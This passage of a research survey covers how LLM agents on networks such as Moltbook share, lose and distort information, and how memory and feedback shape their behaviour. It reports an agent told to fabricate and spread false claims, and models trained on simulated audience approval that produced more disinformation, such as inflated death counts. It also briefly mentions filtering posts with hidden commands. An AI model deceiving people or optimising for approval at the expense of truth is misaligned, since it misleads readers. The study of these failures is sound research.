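Assuming that q equals p is reasonable for copies that have read the same question, but the assumption fails when agents have seen different evidence. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads five answers from a group whose average belief is 90% because its members have seen a relevant document. The agent's expected belief rises to (3 + 4.5)/10, or 75%. If the group has instead been misled and its average belief is 20%, the agent's expected belief falls to 40%.

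Differences in evidence don't make a group better informed if its agents only count answers. Choi and colleagues extend their model to agents with different beliefs and find that a group-level measure still doesn't rise or fall on average. A well-informed agent improves the others' beliefs, but their answers also make its own beliefs less accurate.

A group can correct a mistaken majority when agents share their evidence as well as their answers. If four agents think the settings are in the old folder and a fifth has just seen them in the new one, a vote favours the old folder by four to one. But if the fifth agent reports what it saw, the other four have good reason to change their minds.

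### News in a simulated town

In an early experiment, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) tracked how two pieces of news spread among 25 agents running on ChatGPT. The agents in *Generative Agents* spent two days of game time in a simulated town called Smallville. The software recorded each agent's experiences in a log called the memory stream and retrieved entries based on how recent, important and relevant they were.

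At the start, only Isabella knew that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam knew that he was running for mayor. After two days, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both. Thirteen, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about the candidacy.

The interview question "Did you know there is a Valentine's Day party?" mentions the party, so a "yes" alone would be weak evidence that an agent had already heard about it. The researchers therefore searched the memory stream of each agent that claimed to know, looking for the conversation in which it had heard the news. They found one every time, so none of these agents had made up its answer.

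The details were less reliable. Isabella knew that Sam was running, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Other agents failed to retrieve what they had heard. Rajiv had learned of Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election closely. Of the twelve agents that had heard about Isabella's party, only five came. Three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

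This was a single run with two pieces of news, and Isabella had a reason to spread hers because she wanted guests. Newer studies use more agents or more kinds of news, but they tend to measure whether agents pass news on rather than whether they learn it. *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026), for example, models how likely agents with 32 different personality types are to pass on reports of protests and violence in the Philippines. Baumann and Starnini's larger simulations track resharing. An agent can reshare a post without learning anything from it, so the Smallville study, which checked agents' memory streams, remains better evidence of transmission.

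### When each agent holds part of the answer

Agents could pass on Isabella's news in a single sentence. In a hidden-profile task, the right answer depends on facts held by different members of a group, while the facts they all share favour a wrong answer. Social psychologists developed these tasks in the 1980s to study how groups such as committees make decisions.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, describe a task in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. North Hill therefore looks like the worst choice. But each agent also has one fact of its own:

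- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together suggest that the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is blocked. North Hill is the right choice because people can still reach it by the driveway. Each of the four facts means little on its own, so an agent may not realise that its own fact is important.

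Shared facts also get more chances to come up. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact it has. A fact that all four agents have comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one has. If there are four facts that only one agent has, the chance that all four come up in the same discussion is less than 1%.

People find these tasks hard too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups discussed shared information much more than unshared information, and solved hidden-profile tasks less often than groups whose members had all the facts. Li, Naito and Shirado gave three tasks to human groups and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts. The agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when they all had all the facts.

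The researchers then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and tested 15 models on it. Groups in which each agent had only some of the facts averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best model in groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in groups.

GPT-4.1 generated most of HiddenBench's tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually got wrong when the facts were split among them and they hadn't yet talked. HiddenBench therefore measures how well groups overcome misleading shared knowledge, but it doesn't show how often real groups of agents need to.

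### Prompts and protocols that help

Li, Naito and Shirado found that longer discussion didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20. Telling the agents to be cooperative made little difference. Telling them that they might have different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. These tests used only three tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

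Larger changes came from controlling what the agents exchanged, which the researchers tested on 18 tasks:

| How the group communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software revealed all facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that agents could combine the facts once they had them. Their main problem was that they often agreed on an answer before anyone had mentioned the important facts.

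In the "exchange, then decide" protocol, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the current favourite may be wrong. It then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. The protocol works without telling agents that their information differs. But the early favourite in a hidden-profile task is usually wrong, so asking for objections helps the group, and it might do harm in a group whose first choice was right.

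A test with dissenting agents suggests that this risk is real. Making one of four agents argue against the others raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23.3% to 49.2%, but on the same kind of task it lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 88.9% to 30.6%.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used problems drawn from contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and software instead of invented scenarios. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that together support the right decision but leave it uncertain if any one is missing. They compared one agent that had all these facts with a team whose members had to share them. Across eight models, the team's success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents first had to find the facts in longer source material.

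The first gap may be slightly too large, because the researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when it had all the facts. Still, it shows that agents can have difficulty sharing facts even when their shared knowledge isn't misleading.

Longer messages helped up to a point. GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens and 78.6% when the limit was 128, but did no better with 256. More messages could lower success. In one set of tax problems, some agents had long source texts but none of the necessary facts. Removing their messages raised success from 21.2% to 68.9%, although the agent making the decision had the same useful messages in both cases. A Moltbook feed may cause similar trouble if it contains a few useful posts among many irrelevant ones.

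Training can also improve sharing. Park, Jeong and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding only the quality of the team's final decision. Its score on new problems with four agents rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. The share of discussions in which every agent spoke also rose, from 62.5% to 82.5%.

### What gets lost when agents retell a message

News that reaches an agent has often passed through several others. Researchers study this with a version of the telephone game, in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text and writes a new text for the next agent.

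In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) started with a 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries. The article contained 26 details, such as names, dates, percentages and quotations. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each with Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each agent to share the important parts with the next one. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived.

Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number of details stayed at about nine. If each detail had the same chance of disappearing at every step, and nine were left after 100 steps, about 21 would have remained after 20. The agents seem to have cut the article down to what they considered important and then copied the shorter version fairly faithfully.

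The agents tended to keep names, places and the main sum of money, and to drop quotations, sources and expressions of doubt. A message such as "One user thinks the settings folder may have moved" could become "The settings folder has moved", and later readers would have no reason to doubt it. But very confident texts in the study became more moderate. When several arguments appeared together, the agents kept the strong ones and dropped weaker but valid ones.

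At the end of each chain, the researchers told an agent to present the information to a human reader, but this recovered almost none of the lost details. An agent that sees only the latest message can restore details missing from it only by guessing. People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the original texts, but remembered fewer facts.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) uses the term "attractor" for a form that many different starting texts move towards. The short version of the library story fits this description. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern in the wording of a story in an earlier chain of 50 agents. The word "magic" lasted for almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after a few steps.

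How much information agents preserve depends on what they are asked to do. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated a telephone experiment whose agents had been told to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which had models translate a text back and forth, the amount of distortion depended on the languages, and adding more languages or models often increased it.

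A social network won't necessarily lose as much information as a chain of agents, because the original post stays online and any agent can read it. Retelling matters most when an agent learns something on Moltbook and repeats it elsewhere, or when a thread is so far down the feed that agents see only later posts about it.

### False claims that outlast their source

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one agent deliberately spreads a falsehood. They made up 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as a seventh member of the pop group IVE. Most trials had six agents. The researchers told one, the fabricator, to argue for the claim, and gave the other five, which they call honest, no instructions to favour it.

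The fabricator first wrote a message and published an article on a simulated web that had contained only genuine background pages. In each of the ten rounds that followed, every agent searched this web, saw the top three results, and read its neighbours' messages and its own private notes. The agent then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, and rewrote its notes. The fabricator published another article every round, and so did each honest agent that accepted the claim.

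When the researchers simply asked the models about the claims, acceptance ranged from 0% to 9.1%. After ten rounds, honest agents accepted between 34% and 96% of the claims, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. The average across three network shapes was 94.5% for Qwen3 32B, 50.4% for GPT-5.5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5. The shape of the network affected how quickly agents accepted a claim more than how many eventually accepted it.

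Agents accepted plausible claims most often, but the four Qwen models still accepted 82.4% of the claims the researchers classed as impossible. The stronger models resisted better when the fabricator was a weaker model. When Qwen3 8B fabricated the claims, Claude Opus 5 accepted 10% of a sample of 100 claims and GPT-5.5 accepted 30.6%.

By the measure at the start of this section, a lot of information passed between these agents. Qwen3 14B accepted 0.2% of the claims when asked directly and 90% after taking part in a network. If half of a group of such agents had taken part in a network and half had not, knowing which half an agent belonged to would provide about 0.75 bits of information about its answer, more than the true message about the settings folder provided.

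Articles had most of the influence on which claims agents accepted. In a test with Qwen3 8B, agents accepted 85.0% of claims when they could only search the web and 27.5% when they could only read each other's messages. Adding messages and notes to web search barely changed the acceptance rate.

The agents that accepted these claims may have been reasonable, because the simulated web contained several articles supporting each claim and, in the main trials, none contradicting it. A true report about a new product or band member would reach an agent in much the same way. All 540 claims were false, so the study can't show whether the more resistant models were better at recognising falsehoods or just slower to believe anything new.

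The false claims also persisted after Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator at round 5. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point for both plausible and implausible claims. However, the fabricator's articles stayed online, the honest agents kept their notes, and those that believed the claim kept publishing. Since web search was so influential, the articles may have sustained the belief. A trial that also deleted the articles would show how much the agents' own notes contributed.

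The repeated articles also made the evidence look stronger than it was. If five agents believe a fabricated article and each writes another based on it, there are five more articles that all trace back to the same source. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a study of shared memory in groups of agents, warns against treating the number of agents that state a fact as evidence for it when their sources aren't independent.

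Some agents later used the claims they had accepted. After the trials for 260 of the claims, the researchers asked the agents for three recommendations in the relevant category. When the agents relied on what they had seen during the trial, the nonexistent item appeared in 15.3% of Claude Opus 5's answers and 75.8% of Qwen3 32B's. Letting the agents search again reduced these figures only slightly.

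General warnings and source labels gave little protection. With Qwen3 8B, a reminder to think independently and judge the evidence reduced acceptance of the false claim from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labelling the genuine background pages as official reduced it to 83.4%. Specific corrections worked better, even though they started after the claim had spread. Articles refuting the claim reduced acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction sent to every honest agent reduced it to 27.8%. Moltbook could send such corrections through the checklist that its agents regularly fetch. Banning the account that started a rumour would leave other agents' posts about it online.

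## Experiments on memory and training: how feedback could have lasting effects

In the experiments with invented claims, agents kept believing a falsehood after the agent that started it had left, and their own notes may have contributed. Notes could also let an upvote or a useful comment affect an agent for longer than one visit. Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have such notes.

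### The dispute over Moltbook agents' memory

Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as having "agent-level memory" in a table that compares agent societies. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that its agents have "no persistent memory across sessions", and Li, Han and colleagues write that they "do not appear to possess" autobiographical memory. All three papers relied on Moltbook's public data, which can't settle whether the agents have memory, because an agent's notes are on its owner's computer. The table is also unreliable, since it lists the agents of Smallville as having no memory, although a log of their experiences was central to how they worked.

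OpenClaw's documentation supports Li, Li and Zhou's account of what the agents can do. OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), dated 12 January, 16 days before Moltbook opened, describes daily notes and a file of long-term memory. The agent was supposed to read that day's and the previous day's notes at the start of each session.

Agents could normally see the earlier conversation at each heartbeat as well. OpenClaw's developers added an option to start a fresh session for each heartbeat on 14 March, after Zerhoudi and colleagues had finished their crawl, according to a change note in OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026). A standard OpenClaw agent could therefore carry information from one visit to the next throughout that study. How many agents did so is unknown, because some accounts were simple scripts, and an agent that can take notes may never write any about Moltbook.

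### What gets into the notes

OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". An owner can ask the agent to remember something, and the agent can also record facts without being asked. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw gives the agent a turn to save anything important, then summarises the conversation.

A background process called dreaming then moves some of the daily notes into long-term memory. It selects notes partly by how often the agent has looked them up and for how many different questions. A note that a poem got no upvotes would probably not be moved, unless the agent often checked its notes before posting.

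The agent has to fetch its scores from Moltbook, decide that they matter and write them down, because nothing in this process collects votes. The standard heartbeat doesn't prompt it to do this, since the default instructions don't include maintaining memory. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* also describes a setting that saves money by leaving out the agent's stored files. If an owner combines this setting with fresh sessions, the agent starts each visit without its history or long-term notes.

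Dreaming also excludes material from untrusted sources. This protects against posts that contain hidden commands, but it may block useful lessons. If OpenClaw treats Moltbook as untrusted, which would be sensible for a public website, dreaming won't add a tip from another agent to long-term memory. The safeguard is in the documentation from late 2026, so it may not have applied to the agents in the early studies.

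Moltbook has made feedback easier for agents to notice. Its March 2026 checklist prioritizes replies and starts with a single page, /home, that shows activity on the agent's own posts. This should bring comments into the agent's context, but it may do less for votes, since an agent can't reply to a vote.

### Fifty agents with notes and notifications

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) built a closed network of 50 agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory. The agents had no assigned task. They used a public feed with likes and follows, private messages and group workspaces. An agent woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity. It could then read, reply, post, write to its own memory or stop.

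The researchers ran this world ten times with the model Qwen3.5 122B, for about 700 hours in total. Each run began with the same personas and empty memories. The runs differed only because the model picks its words partly at random, which also affects the timing of later events.

In every run, agents first contacted many others and then dropped most of them. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting once it had been in contact for seven hours in a row. A pair that was talking but had not yet reached seven hours had a 57% chance of falling silent in the next hour, and a silent pair had about a 1% chance of resuming. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became lasting.

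"Contact" includes reading another agent's post, so a lasting pair might be one agent that keeps posting and another that keeps reading. Private messages are better evidence of conversation. Of the ties in which one agent had messaged another, 82% were mutual, which corresponds to about 69% of pairs. On Moltbook, published figures for mutual ties range from 1% to 20% of all ties.

LLM agents can therefore reciprocate a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show that memory is the reason. A private message invites an answer more than a public post does, and it's easier to keep up with 49 others than with thousands. Alisch and colleagues didn't run their world without memory or without notifications, so we can't separate the effects of the two.

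Pairs that had been in contact for longer were also more likely to continue, with the probability levelling off near 90% after seven hours. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement, meaning that contact makes further contact more likely. Selection could produce the same curve, because pairs that are less likely to continue drop out sooner. Suppose 90% of pairs have a 40% chance of continuing each hour, 10% have a 90% chance, and these chances never change. The average chance starts at 45%. After six more hours, nearly all the pairs with the lower chance have dropped out, and the average among the remaining pairs is 87%.

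Twenty-three pairs of agents formed lasting partnerships in at least four of the ten runs, compared with about 12 expected if every agent had kept the same number of partners but chosen them at random. The number of pairs that recurred in at least two or at least three runs was no higher than expected, so the effect is limited to a small number of pairs.

Similar personalities did not predict which pairs would last. Pairs whose first exchange expressed similar and unusually strong emotions were 1.24 times as likely to last as the average pair. But information about these emotions barely improved predictions that already included how much the two had talked at first contact.

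The public feed had likes, but the study did not test whether receiving them changed what agents posted. It shows that agents keep up some relationships when the software notifies them of replies, which is a response to messages rather than to approval.

### Swapping memories and personas

Alisch and colleagues then tested how much an agent's memory affects its behaviour. In a separate world, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They regularly saved a copy of every agent, including its persona and notes, so they could change and test the copies without disturbing the running world.

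Copies of twenty ordinary agents received the authoritarian agent's notes but kept their own personas. The researchers also paired the authoritarian persona with an ordinary agent's notes. Each copy then completed 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of personality and behaviour. On the resulting scale, 0 is the centre of the ordinary agents and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

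| Persona | Notes | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

The paper summarises this as both swaps moving the recipient about 60% of the way towards its donor. The figures are 59% for the notes and 53% for the persona, measured from the ordinary agents' average to the authoritarian agent's average. The swapped agents also lay between the two originals on the main dimensions of the results, so they seem to have become more like the donor. The distances alone wouldn't show this, because an agent given another agent's notes could change in some unrelated way.

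The swap also changed what agents did in a running world. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by the end of the original run. An ordinary agent that received its notes and conversation history took no action on the platforms for 24 hours, whereas an unchanged copy took 49 actions. Two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, also exchanged notes and histories. Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages after receiving Leonard's, and 37% of these went to Leonard's former partners. An unchanged copy of Jacquelynn sent 53 messages.

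These live swaps moved the conversation history along with the notes, so the history may have caused much of the change. A model given a long record of doing nothing may simply keep doing nothing.

Even swapping only the notes doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because an agent's persona influences what it writes down. An authoritarian agent might describe an ordinary disagreement as a failure of discipline. An agent that receives this note gets both the event and the authoritarian view of it, almost as if it had received a second persona file.

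A better test would exchange notes between copies of the same agent with different histories, which the ten runs provide. If Leonard was popular in one run and ignored in another, researchers could give each set of notes to different fresh copies of Leonard and compare what they do. Any consistent difference would come from what had happened to Leonard, including how the other agents had treated him.

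### What failed to recur with other models

The narrowing into a few close pairs depended heavily on the model. With Qwen, an agent had 3.2 lasting partners on average, and one partner accounted for 58% of its lasting contact. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents stayed in touch with 39 of the 49 others and had no clear favourite. With GLM-4.5-Air, they stayed in touch with 23. The researchers ran only one world each with Gemini and GLM, but the differences are very large.

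Llama 4 Scout agents did form a few close pairs, so Alisch and colleagues ran ten worlds with that model too. No pair lasted in four or more of them, and similar emotions in the first exchange no longer predicted anything. The first Llama world had seemed to confirm the link with emotions, but the nine later ones did not.

The set of personas also mattered. Qwen agents with personas based on detailed surveys of real people had about 13 lasting partners each. The swaps involved only one model and one authoritarian donor, so the 60% may not apply to other agents. Notes can probably affect other models' behaviour too, since any model receives them as part of its context.

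### Learning from scores in the context

Notes about feedback are useful only if the model can learn from them. In reinforcement learning, a developer changes a model's weights so that the model does more of what earns a reward. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed and adds the rewards to the text the model reads.

Song, Moeini and Wang (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had a model attempt a task repeatedly and gave each answer a numerical score. Before each new attempt, the model saw all its earlier answers with their scores. The tasks included creative writing, simulated science experiments, olympiad-level mathematics and the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Answers improved as scored attempts accumulated, and the method did significantly better than two established ways of having a model criticise and revise its work. It helped even when the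 same model assigned the scores.

The scores may not have caused the improvement, however, because the model also saw its earlier attempts. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing only the scores. They reversed the scores, replaced them with random ones or removed them, using six models and four benchmarks. The improvement was almost the same each time.

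The models read the scores, but the scores had little effect. Instructions to explore, repeat what had worked or reason about the rewards also made little difference. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models learn mostly by using their earlier attempts as examples, much like any other examples in a prompt.

This makes it less likely that an owner could get an agent to respond to votes just by having it fetch its scores and telling it to write more of what did well. It also suggests why agents might keep writing the same kind of post. If an agent's recent posts are in its context, they serve as examples for the next one, so an agent that has written ten poems may write an eleventh regardless of how the first ten scored.

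Kwon and colleagues tested only raw lists of attempts and scores. An agent could also compare its posts and write a conclusion in its notes, such as "Readers prefer short guides about backups". At its next visit, it would read something close to an instruction, and agents often follow instructions, so this might work better than a raw list.

### How an upvote differs from a score

A score in the Game of 24 arrives immediately and depends only on the answer. If the numbers don't make 24, the model definitely needs a different answer. An upvote arrives late or not at all, and it may depend on where the post appeared in the feed, who wrote it and which agents were active. The agent also doesn't repeat the same task, because its next post is usually about something else.

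Most agents write too few posts to distinguish real differences in feedback from this noise. Suppose 60% of an agent's guides get at least one upvote, compared with 45% of its other posts. The agent would need about 170 posts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Agents that posted in Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawl averaged 11 posts in total.

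An agent can save a conclusion to memory on weak evidence. If a post about lobsters got twelve upvotes, the agent might note that readers love lobsters and then write about them for a month. The upvotes would have had a lasting effect even if the post had succeeded by luck and the note were wrong.

Comments can be much more specific than votes, so if notifications and notes make agents more responsive, the effect should appear first in corrections and answers to comments. A preference for popular subjects should appear only later, if at all.

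### Training on audience approval

A developer who trains on votes doesn't face the same shortage of data. A million posts may clearly show a difference that can't be seen in 11, and retraining can build it into the model's weights. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this kind of training affects a model's behaviour.

The experiments used two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the social media task, the model turned a news article into posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personas. Each read two versions, wrote down some thoughts and chose the version they preferred. "Engagement" here means these simulated choices, not clicks by people.

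El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to produce the version that most of the audience had chosen, along with the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. If a is the article, m the preferred version with its reasoning, and tᵢ the thoughts of audience member i about the two versions, training reduces the quantity

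L = −log P(m | a) − λ Σ log P(tᵢ | a, both versions)

where P is the probability that the model gives to a text. Rejection fine-tuning sets λ to 0 and text feedback sets it to 1. The loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to write what the audience preferred. Neither term checks whether the post is true.

El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 other articles. GPT-4o judged whether the posts contained disinformation or encouraged unsafe behaviour, and human raters checked the method.

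| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Disinformation, before → after | Unsafe encouragement, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

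The abstract highlights the second row, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One type of error was inflating the number of deaths reported in an article. With Llama, disinformation fell, although that model had started with a much higher rate. So training on approval doesn't always make posts less truthful.

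The wider pattern is still worrying. El and Zou also trained the models to write sales pitches and election messages, and measured five kinds of harm across the three tasks. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and kind of harm, all except disinformation in Llama's social media posts. Many of the increases were small, but they occurred even though the models had instructions to remain truthful.

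El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests that text that pleases a simulated audience can also please humans, at least in sales. El and Zou did not repeat the check for social media posts.

Training a model on Moltbook's votes would do little to prevent such effects. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified the ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content. Together, these authors had received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes, so a model trained on those votes would have almost no examples of disapproval to learn from.

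### How the four routes compare

Feedback can affect an agent's later behaviour through its context, its notes, its owner's edits or retraining. These routes differ in how soon they work, how long the effect lasts and how well researchers have tested them.

| Route | Earliest effect | How long it can last | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The next thing the agent writes | Until the software shortens or resets the conversation | Strong for other agents' messages; weak for scores, according to Kwon and colleagues |
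| Notes | The next session | Until the agent or owner changes them, if the agent reads them | Notes changed behaviour in Alisch and colleagues' swaps, but they did not test votes |
| Owner's edits | The next session after the edit | Until the next edit | Persona files strongly shape posts; how often votes lead owners to edit them is unknown |
| Retraining | The next version of the model | As long as people use that version | El and Zou found clear changes, with a simulated audience |

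The strongest evidence that approval itself changes what a model writes comes from retraining, but retraining is also the mechanism that least resembles what happened on Moltbook in early 2026. It would affect every agent running the new model, so the result would not look like one agent learning from its own successes.

Notes are the most plausible way for a single agent to learn from its own feedback over weeks. The software supports them and they can affect behaviour, but evidence is missing on whether agents record feedback at all.

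### An experiment with random votes

Researchers could separate these explanations by running their own agents on a private network and assigning the votes at random. A private network would also keep false votes off Moltbook and let the researchers see everything that enters each agent's context.

Each agent could have a persona with two equal interests, such as birds and chess. The researchers would toss a coin for each agent to decide which interest earns upvotes, and measure how often the agent writes about that interest rather than the other. If votes have no effect, the average share should stay at 50%, even if the model tends to write more about birds, or if chess is in the news, because about half the agents get upvotes for each interest.

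The agents would be divided at random into four groups:

| | Notes kept between sessions | Notes erased between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Notifications of votes on** | Group A | Group B |
| **Notifications of votes off** | Group C | Group D |

In groups C and D, agents could still look up their scores, as on Moltbook. The researchers would use the same model version and persona files throughout, which rules out retraining and owners' edits. They would give votes for two weeks, then stop, clear every agent's conversation history and watch what the agents post for another week.

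If agents in both A and B favour the rewarded subject while the votes are coming in, but only those in A do so afterwards, the notes made the effect last. If agents in A respond and those in C don't, agents can use votes but seldom look for them. If no group responds although the logs show that A and B received their scores, the problem lies in how the model uses the scores, as Kwon and colleagues' results would predict.

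The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose the share of posts on the rewarded subject has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across agents. About 70 agents per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift from 50% to 55% within a group. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups would take about 140 agents in each.

At the end, the researchers could copy notes from agents rewarded for birds into some fresh agents, and notes from agents rewarded for chess into others, all with the same persona. If the two groups of new agents favour different subjects, the notes must be responsible. Since agents with the same persona wrote both sets of notes, this would avoid the main weakness of the swaps with the authoritarian agent.

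The votes should be frequent and clear at first, then as rare and uneven as on Moltbook. An agent that responds only to the clear votes can learn from approval but gets too little of it on Moltbook to do so. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several models, because Alisch and colleagues' results varied so much between models.
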